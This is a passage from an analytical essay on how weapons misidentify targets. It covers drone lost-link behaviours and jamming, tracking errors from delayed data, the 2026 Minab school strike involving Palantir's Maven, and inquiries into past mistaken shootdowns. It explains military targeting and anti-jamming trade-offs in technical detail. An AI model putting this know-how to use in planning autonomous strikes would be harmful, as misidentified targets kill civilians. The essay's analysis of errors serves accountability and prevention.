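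The search for a lost target raises a similar problem. The post says that the software stores the target's last position, the time and its confidence, but describes no check that a vehicle found later is the same one. The software might therefore mistake a second radar vehicle near the last position for the first. That may be acceptable if the commander approved any radar vehicle in the area, but not if the commander approved only the first.

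The post gives neither the false alarm rate nor the number of harmless vehicles present. Terrain adds further doubt. Andreas Hellander, Scaleout's chief executive, says a model trained in a desert will not work well in a city, according to TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems*. The company addresses this by frequently retraining models on new field data, but a drone without a link cannot receive the new model until it reconnects.

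A test in Florida in the same month left more to the operator. Auterion (2026), which makes drone software, says one person commanded three drones that destroyed three separate targets. According to Army Recognition's *Auterion conducts first U.S. kinetic drone swarm strike controlled by single operator*, the operator set the objectives and authorised the use of force, while the software handled navigation and final guidance. However, an operator with three targets has less time to examine each one, particularly if all three communication links begin to fail together.

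### What a drone can do without a link

A drone usually treats its link as lost when no valid message has arrived for a set period, called a timeout. A short timeout makes it abandon attacks after brief interruptions, while a long one lets it keep following old instructions after the link has failed. At 20 metres per second, a drone with a five-second timeout travels 100 metres before it detects the loss.

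When a weapon loses contact with its operator, its lost-link behaviour determines what it does next. Designers can combine behaviours, for example by having a drone circle for a minute before it returns.

| Behaviour | Risk of hitting the wrong target | Military cost |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | Low, but a navigation error can bring an armed drone down in the wrong place | The attack fails, the drone needs fuel for the return flight, and an enemy may follow it to the launch site |
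| Loiter until contact resumes | Low while waiting, higher if the operator resumes without identifying the target again | The drone uses up its battery, and the enemy has time to shoot it down or move the target |
| Abort and come down or self-destruct | Low for the planned target, but people below may be in danger | The force loses both the attack and the drone |
| Disarm the warhead | Very low, apart from injury from the falling drone | The attack fails, and the enemy may recover an intact drone |
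| Continue to the marked target | Moderate, depending on the operator's last clear picture and how well the lock holds | Few attacks fail, but nobody can call one off |
| Search for a new target | Highest, because the software chooses the object | Few attacks fail, but decoys may draw some of them, and friendly vehicles are at risk |

A jammer that cuts a drone's link may also block GPS, so a drone trying to return may have to find its way by inertial navigation or by comparing the ground with a map. Even if it arrives, friendly troops may mistake it for an enemy drone and shoot at it. Many attack drones are built for a one-way flight and don't carry enough battery power to return.

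If the weapon loiters until contact returns, the operator still makes the decision, but the scene may have changed. After two minutes without contact, a lorry in the same place may be a different one. The operator should therefore identify it again instead of relying on the old mark, and the software can delete the mark after a set time so that the operator has to do this.

Some makers design their weapons to give up the attack if they lose contact. Blaze, an interceptor drone made by the Latvian company Origin Robotics, can lock on to an aircraft by itself, but a human must confirm the attack. UNIAN reports that Blaze destroys itself if its link breaks. This is sensible for a defensive drone that may be flying over its own country, but it would be less attractive for an attack drone that has flown a long way to reach a valuable target.

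Where a drone comes down can matter as much as whether it gives up the attack. Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, says that Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen to be (Stanovych, 2026). If he is right, disrupting such a drone over a city only moves the explosion elsewhere. Disarming the warhead would prevent that, but an attacker has little incentive to spare the city it is attacking.

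Searching for a new target is the riskiest thing a weapon can do after losing contact, because most of the software's alerts are false where targets are rare. An operator with a link could reject many of these, but a drone that attacks the first vehicle it classifies as a launcher would usually hit something other than a launcher. The risk therefore depends heavily on how small and well chosen the search area is.

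The Pentagon's directive separates the last two behaviours, since it requires that a semi-autonomous weapon that loses its link not select new targets.

### Does a jammer become an off switch?

The main objection to any stand-down rule is that an enemy could exploit it. If every drone breaks off its attack when it loses contact, a jammer beside an ammunition depot protects the depot from all of them. The enemy will place its jammers near its most valuable targets.

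Suppose, in a hypothetical attack by 100 drones, that 60 lose contact before impact, and 30 of those already have a marked target. If all 60 abort, 40 attacks continue. If the drones with a marked target carry on, 70 attacks continue. If the other 30 may also search for new targets, all 100 attacks continue, but software alone has chosen the target in 30 of them.

The objection is strong against a rule that makes every drone stand down, but weaker against one that lets a drone continue only towards a target a human has already chosen. Under the second rule, jamming stops only the drones that lose contact before the operator has marked a target. The number stopped depends on whether operators can identify targets before their drones come within the jammer's range. By the rule of thumb above, an operator can identify a lorry 2.5 metres wide from about 190 metres away with the wide-angle camera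 and from about 1,900 metres with the zoomed camera. If jamming cuts the video 500 metres from the lorry, an operator with the wide-angle camera never gets a good enough picture, while one with the zoomed camera has about 1,400 metres of flight in which to decide.

A force with cheap cameras can also use a separate reconnaissance drone to identify the target from farther away, but the operator still has to mark the same vehicle in the attack drone's poorer picture. Operators who fear losing the link may mark targets before they can identify them.

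Limits on time and area reduce the remaining risk. The weapon should have two time limits. One should run from the last contact with the operator, because people may arrive after the operator's last view of the scene. The other, usually shorter, should run from when the software loses sight of the target, because it may then confuse the target with another vehicle. A drone that loses its link 300 metres from a parked launcher needs 15 seconds to reach it at 20 metres per second. A 20-second limit would let most such attacks finish while leaving little time for the scene to change. A five-minute limit would be much harder to justify, especially if the target is moving.

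An area limit prevents the drone from following a vehicle out of the approved area and into a town. The drone can stay within the limit only if it knows its own position, and jamming may have cut off that information too. Given the inertial drift calculated earlier, a boundary drawn 500 metres from the target gives little protection after five minutes without GPS. After 20 seconds the error is only two metres, which is another reason to keep the time short.

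These limits cause some attacks to fail. A moving target may drive behind a building and survive because the time runs out, and an enemy that learns the limits can try to outlast them with smoke. This is still much harder than switching on a jammer. A jammer also has to transmit, which reveals its position and makes it a target.

If the drone were allowed to search for new targets after losing contact, jamming would almost never stop it, but would remove human control. The enemy would choose when that happened, and the drone might be above a town at the time. Some forces may accept this because radio silence has military advantages. Beskrestnov told UNN that AI can make attack drones less visible to Ukrainian electronic intelligence, and Ukrainian officials say the group of drones in the Zaporizhzhia attack gave off no radio traffic. Such drones have no operator link to jam. The city's defenders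 have instead put up about 240 miles of netting, according to Tom's Hardware, and set plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition.

Fibre-optic control avoids the choice between standing down and acting alone. As it flies, the drone unwinds a thin glass cable that carries both pictures and commands. Radio jamming cannot block this link, and the drone emits no control signal for the enemy to detect. The picture stays clear even when the drone flies low behind trees or buildings, so the operator can watch the target and call off the attack until the last moment. This is probably the best option for avoiding misidentification at short range.

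The fibre-optic cable has drawbacks. Its weight reduces the explosive or battery that a small drone can carry, and its length caps the drone's range. It can snag on branches, wires or rubble, so the pilot has to avoid sharp turns and flying back over the same route. Used cables litter the ground, and an enemy who finds one may be able to follow it towards the launch site. Large groups of drones can tangle their cables. Each drone also usually needs its own pilot, so armies lose the saving in personnel that makes autonomy attractive to smaller forces. A cable can also break in the final approach, so even a fibre-optic drone needs a programmed response to losing contact.

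## How does late or outdated data produce a wrong target?

Data can be too old to use even when the link that carries it works perfectly. A sighting of a moving lorry is out of date within seconds, while a record of a building's use may stay correct for decades and then become wrong without anyone noticing. Latency usually leads to a strike on the wrong vehicle, but an outdated record can lead to a strike on the building planners intended to hit, even though their reason for choosing it no longer holds.

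### What 20 seconds can do

A sighting goes through several steps before anyone can act on it. The drone compresses the picture, the link carries it, software at a command post finds the vehicle, and a person may check the result before passing it to the crew of another weapon. Suppose these steps take 20 seconds in all and the vehicle travels at up to 15 m/s (54 km/h). It may then be anywhere within this distance of the reported position:

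r = v · t = 15 × 20 = 300 metres

A circle with that radius covers about 0.28 km². If similar vehicles are scattered at random, with ten per square kilometre, the circle holds about 2.8 others on average. The chance that it holds no others is e^(−2.8), or about 6%. The delay creates the same kind of circle that a drone has to search when a building hides the lorry it is following, even though nothing blocked the camera.

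| Delay | Radius | Other similar vehicles, on average | Chance of no others | Chance that a random pick is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 30 m | 0.03 | 97% | 99% |
| 5 s | 75 m | 0.18 | 84% | 92% |
| 10 s | 150 m | 0.7 | 49% | 72% |
| 20 s | 300 m | 2.8 | 6% | 33% |
| 60 s | 900 m | 25 | almost 0% | 4% |

The last column assumes that the weapon picks one of the similar vehicles in the circle at random. With *m* others on average, its chance of picking the right one is (1 − e^(−m)) / m. Doubling the delay quadruples *m*, so a system that works well with a five-second delay can be close to useless with a 20-second delay.

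Software can do much better than a random pick if it also knows the vehicle's speed and direction. If the vehicle drives straight on and the measured speed is off by 1 m/s, the prediction is 20 metres out after 20 seconds. But if the vehicle turned at a right angle just after the sighting, the prediction is about 424 metres out, which is worse than using the old position, 300 metres away.

### Swapped and duplicate tracks

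Track association usually begins with a gate, an area around each track's predicted position. The software considers only the observations inside it. A common rule accepts an observation if:

distance from the prediction ≤ 3 · √(σ_t² + σ_o²)

Here σ_t is the typical error of the prediction and σ_o is the typical error of the observation. If these are 10 and 5 metres, the gate extends about 34 metres. If a delay raises the prediction error to 40 metres, the gate extends 121 metres and covers 13 times the area. The gate has to widen because a narrower one would often exclude the correct vehicle, but the wider gate also includes nearby vehicles.

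A gap between sightings can make tracking software swap the labels of two vehicles. Suppose two lorries start 100 metres apart and drive towards each other, each at 15 m/s, and the eastbound one is labelled "launcher". At the next sighting, five seconds later, the launcher has moved 75 metres east and the other lorry is 25 metres from the launcher's starting point. Software that matches each sighting to the nearest old position will give the launcher's label to the wrong lorry. Predicting each lorry's motion prevents this swap, but the same prediction can cause a swap if the lorries meet, stop and turn back during a longer gap.

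A swap leaves no obvious trace, since both tracks continue smoothly. Suppose each close pass between the same two lorries has a 10% chance of swapping their labels. After *n* passes, the chance that the label is on the right lorry is:

(1 + 0.8ⁿ) / 2

The chance that the label is still correct is about 76% after three passes and 66% after five. Good software lowers the confidence it shows for the identity after each ambiguous pass, even when the position is well established. If the display keeps showing the original confidence, the operator has no reason to check again. Aircraft tracks can also swap labels, which is one way an airliner can be marked as hostile.

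Late data can also produce duplicate tracks. Suppose one drone reports the launcher promptly and a second drone's report arrives 20 seconds late. If the software records the late report under its arrival time, the launcher appears to be 300 metres behind its real position. That is far outside a 34-metre gate, so the software opens a second track and the operator's map shows two launchers. After destroying the real one, a crew may search for the other and find an ordinary lorry near the false position.

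The opposite error is to merge two vehicles into one track. If a bus is driving close behind the launcher, the software may treat both as one object, which leaves the bus out of the estimate of harm to bystanders.

A single sighting can also arrive twice by different routes, for example directly from the drone and through a neighbouring unit's report. Software that counts these as independent observations will calculate too high a confidence level, and the operator will see a confirmed target even though the second report adds no evidence.

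Some of these errors have fairly simple remedies. Each report can carry the time of the observation and a number that identifies the original sighting. The software can then recalculate the track from that time and discard duplicate reports. The recalculation requires the sensors' clocks to agree, and GPS jamming or spoofing can put them out of sync.

A force can also make sightings expire. If it accepts an average of *m* other similar vehicles in the circle, and there are *ρ* of them per unit of area, the longest acceptable delay is:

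t = √(m / (π · ρ)) / v

With *m* set at 0.1 and a speed of 15 m/s, the time limit is just under four seconds where there are ten similar vehicles per square kilometre, and about 38 seconds in a desert with one per ten square kilometres. A single limit used everywhere would therefore be too loose in towns or needlessly strict in open country.

### The strike on the school at Minab

A building's coordinates do not go out of date in this way, but its use can change. Suppose that 0.5% of the sites on a target list (an invented rate) become civilian each year. After seven years without an update, about 3.4% of the records would be wrong, which is three or four sites on a list of 100 and about 34 on a list of 1,000. A longer list therefore needs more checking in total, even if each record is as reliable as those on a shorter list.

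On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The fullest public account is Bloomberg's reconstruction, which the Los Angeles Times reprinted as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies largely on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, who described a series of smaller failures and missed chances to prevent the strike.

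Casualty figures vary. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Airwars (2026), a British group that monitors air strikes, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) reports that Iranian authorities put the total at 168. An early statement from Iran's judiciary gave at least 110 children but listed 66 boys and 54 girls, which makes 120. Iranian state media have also reported 168 children and 14 adults, a total of 182.

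The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall between the school and the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. Commercial images examined for Bloomberg's account show separate walls and entrances by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school operated openly, less than 100 yards from the base.

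At least one American analyst noticed the changes and, in 2019, logged remarks about them in a digital system that was not connected to the main target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that later reviews of the building also did not lead to an update. The site therefore remained classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility until the day of the strike.

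The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the planners' imagery was seven years old. If so, the pictures dated from about 2019, after the walls and the playground had appeared, so old imagery alone may not explain the mistake. A recent picture would have helped only if someone had examined it for signs of civilian use, not just to confirm that the building in the file was still there.

The missiles at Minab hit a site that planners had put on their target list, so the known facts point to a wrong record rather than a navigation error or a swapped track. No reporting shows jamming or spoofing there.

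### Why the database kept the old entry

The main target database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs it, plans to replace it with a more automated system called MARS, but The Decoder reports that the change is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had already pointed out long-standing deficiencies. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. Some of the target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

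Connecting the databases would have helped at Minab only if it had led someone to decide whether the site's classification should change. An analyst's remark about a new wall does not change the classification automatically, and a database may hold thousands of such remarks. Someone has to judge whether the change matters, and until then targeting staff need to see that the classification is in question. MARS might make this easier, but a more automated database could also spread a wrong entry faster.

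The military has a separate, optional step called target vetting for checking the intelligence behind a target. One former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable that a commander would skip it for the first day of a new campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, began vetting this site. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career field in which he could barely find people by 2017.

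Cohen reports in the CNN article *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* that senior commanders bypassed warnings in important databases that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency" and that it contributed directly to the school strike. If they are right, the error could have been caught even without the missing 2019 note, because a warning about the age of the data could have prompted a check by someone who had never heard of the school.

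The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, which map the people and buildings around a target, were another possible check. The Biden administration expanded them after an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, but Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, later dismantled most of them. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Reviews by these teams had become routine, though not mandatory, but no team member reviewed the school site before the strike. A review might have uncovered the school, but Bloomberg's account does not establish whether it would have.

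### Speed and the Maven Smart System

The American government wanted an overwhelming opening attack in the Iran war. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total at 13,000 after a month. Airwars found that the first days of the war involved far more targeted sites than any recent American or Israeli campaign (The Intercept, 2026).

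The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg's reporting, says the collapse of diplomatic talks left only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets for the opening list. Staff had once needed hours to list proposed targets and assess how well they served an operation's aims. With Maven, much of that work took several minutes.

Maven, made by the American software company Palantir, combines more than 150 data sources into one picture for commanders. The school's record went into Maven with the old classification, and the school appeared among the targets recommended for the first day. The error was already in the record, so it did not depend on how accurately Maven's software recognises objects in pictures.

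Accounts differ on how much the software proposed on its own. The Decoder mentions earlier reports that Claude, an Anthropic language model that the company and Palantir built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports more cautiously that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to find points of interest for intelligence officers. Neither account shows that software decided to attack the school, and people reviewed the target afterwards.

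Those reviews involved intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, and confidence in the military classification stayed high throughout. Reviewers who all rely on the same wrong entry may all miss the error for the same reason. A lawyer, for example, can correctly judge that a naval headquarters is a lawful target without learning that the building is a school. If five reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of catching the error, at least one would catch it about 97% of the time.

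Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Bloomberg's sources could not explain why. Palantir responded that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said users of such tools often develop a different understanding from the one in the contract.

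### Human error or reliance on AI?

Early accounts blamed people. In March, officials told The New York Times that the mistake was unlikely to have come from new technology and probably reflected a common human error in wartime. An earlier case gives this explanation some support, because it shows that a force can bomb the wrong building from an old record without modern AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, flawed intelligence led American forces to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The CIA's director, George Tenet, later told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because staff were overstretched, according to TRT World, a Turkish broadcaster.

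By September, the officials who spoke to Bloomberg were citing overreliance on AI as one cause, along with gaps in the data, the rush to finish the list and staff cuts. Software can contribute to such an error without malfunctioning. It lets a small staff process a long list, and a polished display that combines many sources can make it look as though someone has checked each one. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that forces mainly use these systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. By that measure, a longer list is better even if no one has time to check the records behind it.

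The outdated record was probably a more basic cause of the strike than Maven. Maven would probably not have recommended the school if the record had been correct. The school might still have been hit without Maven, because the record would still have been wrong, though a slower process would have produced a shorter first-day list or left more time to question each site. The software made it easier to act on the record at great speed, but commanders and political leaders chose to move that fast.

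The case for blaming reliance on AI would be stronger if someone skipped a check because they believed Maven had done it. Bloomberg's account establishes that people held this belief, but not that it affected any particular check. CNN's report weakens the case, because commanders who knowingly bypassed a warning were not relying on software to warn them. But it is unclear where those warnings appeared. If Maven imported the records without the warnings, its design would be partly to blame, while a commander who saw a warning in Maven and ignored it would be harder to excuse.

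Attributing the strike to human error does not excuse it. Human Rights Watch (2026) rejected the description of the strike as a "blameless mistake", arguing that the military clearly had not taken all feasible precautions. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The finding is not binding.

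The evidence that could settle much of this remains secret. The inquiry's initial findings reached Central Command in April, but by early July the Pentagon had not asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official told CNN that the inquiry was meant to replace that review. In October, Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. As of 22 November, the Pentagon had still not stated the causes, according to the Russian site 72news, which was summarizing an article in The Atlantic. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, though Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, acknowledged that the attack "correlated" with American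 strikes.

### What Central Command changed

Central Command has nevertheless changed its procedures. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a Bloomberg report, says the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The command also uses more public information about civilian activity and has tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. According to Bloomberg's September reconstruction, the new checks have caught some anomalies.

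These changes address the right problem, since the walls, the playground and the school's open operation were all visible in sources outside the military's own records. But Maven cannot correct the authoritative databases by itself, so a person still has to update the entry after the software flags it. Otherwise the old classification may return in another plan or through another program. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that outdated intelligence could cause another such strike.

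The flags' usefulness also depends on how staff treat unflagged sites. In the invented list of 1,000 targets, 34 records are outdated. If the software flags 80% of those and 10% of the accurate records, it produces about 124 flags, of which about 27 are correct. Reviewers might check that many in a few days. But about seven outdated records would go unflagged, and staff who expect Maven to find stale data would have little reason to look at them again.

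## What do investigated shootdowns show about the causes of misidentification?

The planners who approved the strike at Minab had days to review it, but an air defence crew may have only a minute to decide whether an approaching aircraft is an enemy. Official inquiries into mistaken shootdowns provide some of the best evidence of how these decisions go wrong, because investigators can study recordings and question the crew.

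Most of these cases predate machine learning. The computers followed tracks and, at most, sorted them by rules that engineers had written, so the cases cannot show how often a modern neural network errs. They are still useful for studying the steps around a classification, because a system that uses a neural network also needs correct settings and current codes, and someone still has to judge its output under pressure.

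### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system used a powerful radar and computers to track many aircraft at once, but the crew still had to identify each aircraft's type. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the system's recordings with what the crew remembered. Because the US military was investigating itself, the recordings are stronger evidence than its finding that nobody was negligent.

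The Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both civilian and military aircraft, while Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian boats. Local directives told crews to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so the airliner had a hostile label before anyone had examined it. An operator checked the airline timetable, but the aircraft was 27 minutes behind any scheduled departure.

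The next error came from IFF, which aircraft can answer in several modes. The airliner replied throughout in Mode III, which all aircraft can use, but an operator on Vincennes saw a Mode II code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. His IFF display accepted replies from one area at a time, and that area did not move with the track he had selected. He left it over the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards the ship. The inquiry concluded that the Mode II reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, helped by weather that carried radio signals unusually far.

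Aegis never attached the Mode II code to the airliner's track. But the operator announced the code over an internal voice circuit, and a colleague tagged the track "F-14" on the large screen in front of the captain. From then on, the crew saw a label that Aegis's IFF data did not support.

The tapes show the airliner climbing steadily from 900 feet to 13,500 feet, where the missiles hit it. Yet when it was about 15 nautical miles away, an operator began reporting that it was descending, as an attacker might. The inquiry never fully explained this. Navy medical specialists suggested that, under stress, he had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack he expected. The inquiry also thought he might have confused altitude with distance, which was falling, or read out the distance correctly while his listeners took it for altitude.

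Another explanation is that a track number was reused. Vincennes first labelled the airliner 4474, while the frigate USS Sides labelled it 4131. The ships' computers correctly recognised that both numbers referred to one aircraft and kept 4131. The number 4474 then reappeared in a British destroyer's data, assigned to a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Captain Will Rogers asked about 4474 and was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the strike aircraft. *The Vicennes incident*, a paper written about five years after the shootdown, also considers a track-number mix-up as a possible cause.

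The recorded speeds give this theory some support. The airliner flew at about 380 knots in its last minutes, but crew members remembered 445 or 450, and the tapes show that a console operator had briefly selected the other aircraft at 448. But the inquiry found that the data link never gave two aircraft the same number at once. It also traced one recollection of a low altitude, 7,800 feet, to the airliner's fall after the missiles hit. Someone could still have used the old number aloud, so the theory is plausible but unproven. The theory cannot explain the F-14 label, which came earlier.

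Several people could have caught the mistake. The officer advising Rogers on air threats had the correct altitude on his console but did not check it, because he trusted the colleagues making the reports. The large screens could not show live altitude. Another officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The captain of Sides also thought it was an airliner, according to the Navy's history, but stayed silent because he assumed Aegis gave Vincennes a better picture.

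The crew also tried to check by radio. The airliner never answered, and the inquiry thought its pilots were probably too busy after take-off to monitor the emergency frequency. The inquiry also found that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling. Some addressed an "Iranian F-14", which no airline pilot would take to mean their own aircraft.

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. He had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles but waited until the aircraft was about half that distance away, which gained him roughly a minute and a half. During that wait the airliner climbed nearly 3,000 feet. The first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before his decision to fire.

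Senior officers disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last report of it might have been decisive. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably was not, because the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered. Crowe also argued that removing the F-14 label would have changed little, because the crew would have kept treating the track as an assumed enemy, its default label. If he was right, that default label contributed more to the shootdown than the IFF mistake did.

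Afterwards, Crist ordered a correction to the rule that labelled every track from Iran as an assumed enemy. The inquiry recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens, find a way to make the IFF area follow the selected track, and train crews with simulated airliners present. Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

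### The Patriot shootdowns

On 22 March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had wrongly classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, so its operators believed that the battery was the target.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains how the computer could classify a large jet as a hostile missile. The computer identified such missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them when it began descending to land. The RAF's board of inquiry said the criteria should have been much narrower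 and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

The missing IFF reply removed the main protection against this error. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted mode, was working, but the Tornado did not reply. The board concluded that the aircraft's IFF set had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. If the power failure disabled the whole set, those codes would not have saved this Tornado, but they could have protected an aircraft on which only Mode 4 had failed.

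The crew had few other ways to check. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They were watching up to 50 tracks, according to FlightGlobal.

The RAF board says the crew had about a minute to decide. *Lessons learned blue blue air defence capabilities*, published on The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from classification to the Tornado's destruction. The longer figure includes the missile's flight, which may explain part of the difference. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board thought that if this crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

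*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures. The RAF board lists eight contributory factors, including those procedures. The board's explanation is more convincing because some IFF sets are bound to fail in a large air campaign, and classification rules have to allow for that.

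After the accident, the commander of the RAF's Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The ministry said it was implementing the recommendations. The United States controlled the Patriot's classification criteria, so the board could only ask British liaison officers to follow up on what the Americans did.

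In the same war, a Patriot killed US Navy pilot Nathan White as he was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, *Patriot missile*, 2004). The AI Incident Database, which reprints the article, lists his death as a misclassification followed by human approval to fire. Some accounts blame false tracks on the battery's radar, but that cause is less firmly established than the broad criteria and silent IFF in the Tornado case.

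### Ukraine International Airlines 752

On 8 January 2020 two Iranian missiles destroyed a Ukrainian airliner about five minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had raised its air defence alert a few hours earlier and put the military in charge of clearing departures. The military had cleared this flight, according to AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020), so the information needed to identify the aircraft existed before it took off.

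Iran's first report says that the crew had moved the air defence unit without realigning its radar. Binnie (2020), writing for the defence publisher Janes, gives the error as 107 degrees and names the weapon as a Tor-M1, a short-range missile system on a tracked vehicle. The airliner was flying north-west, on a course of 309 degrees, according to World of Aviation. The misalignment turned this into a false course:

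309° + 107° − 360° = 56°

To the operator, the airliner therefore seemed to be flying north-east. The map in Iran's report also gives 56 degrees, although the text gives 52. The same rotation moved the aircraft's apparent position by:

2 · R · sin(107° / 2) ≈ 1.6 · R

Here *R* is the distance from the radar to the aircraft. An airliner 10 km away would appear about 16 km from its true position. Its distance, height and speed would still be correct, because rotating the whole radar picture does not change them. The operator could have received three readings that fitted a departing airliner, but a position and course that did not match any cleared flight.

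The operator reported the object to his command as a threat but received no reply, according to WGBH's *Iranian Report Details Chain of Mistakes in Shooting Down Ukrainian Passenger Plane* (2020). Iran's final report says he then fired without the required approval. He was supposed to hold fire if he received no reply, much like a drone that aborts its attack when it loses its link, but nothing physically stopped him from firing.

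A Canadian government forensic team that assessed Iran's claims considers this account incomplete. *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752* argues that the unit's immediate command should have noticed such a large misalignment. The unit had very likely contacted its command about earlier departures that morning, and those flights would also have appeared in the wrong places. *Command and Control Failures* adds that Iran's coordination centre could see civilian radar and flight data for the airliner.

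The Canadian argument is partly an inference from Iran's stated procedures, but the geometry supports it. A radar misaligned by 107 degrees shows every aircraft in the wrong direction, so a single comparison with a known flight would have exposed the error. Blaming only the operator does not explain why nobody made that comparison. The published accounts do not establish exactly how long he had, but it was at most about five minutes, the length of the flight. Iran has disclosed little about what its air defences have changed since.

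### The F-18 and USS Gettysburg

On 22 December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 Super Hornet from its own carrier group over the Red Sea. Both aviators survived. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking the group with drones and missiles. The cruiser's crew mistook the jet for an anti-ship cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

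Gettysburg also fired at a second Super Hornet and narrowly missed it. Business Insider, which reviewed the Navy's investigation, reports that the ship targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire. A single misread track would not easily explain all three errors, so the crew probably could no longer reliably tell which aircraft were friendly.

Navy investigators blamed a lack of training with the carrier group, weak cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, Janes reports. Forceful backup means crew members speak up firmly when they believe a colleague is making a mistake. In 1988 an officer on Vincennes suggested the correct identification as a possibility, but he did not press it hard enough to stop the attack.

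Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a quick series of missteps that followed a long pattern of failed equipment and rushed training. The group had a code word, "Bittersweet", for a possible friendly-fire incident, but it could only help if someone suspected the mistake before the missile was launched, and commanders recognised the danger too late to use it.

The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that officials stressed the shootdown was preventable despite the constant threat. The U.S. Navy says it has taken accountability actions and needs to keep investing in its people. Better training addresses the teamwork failures, but crews also need working equipment that shows them where their own aircraft are.

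### Did a human in the loop help?

Each of these launches required a person to act, so human approval does not guarantee that a force will avoid such errors. On Vincennes, the crew overrode correct data with a mistaken report. The U.S. Department of Defense inquiry concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information from Aegis. By contrast, the Patriot crew trusted a wrong classification, and the Iranian operator trusted an incorrectly configured display.

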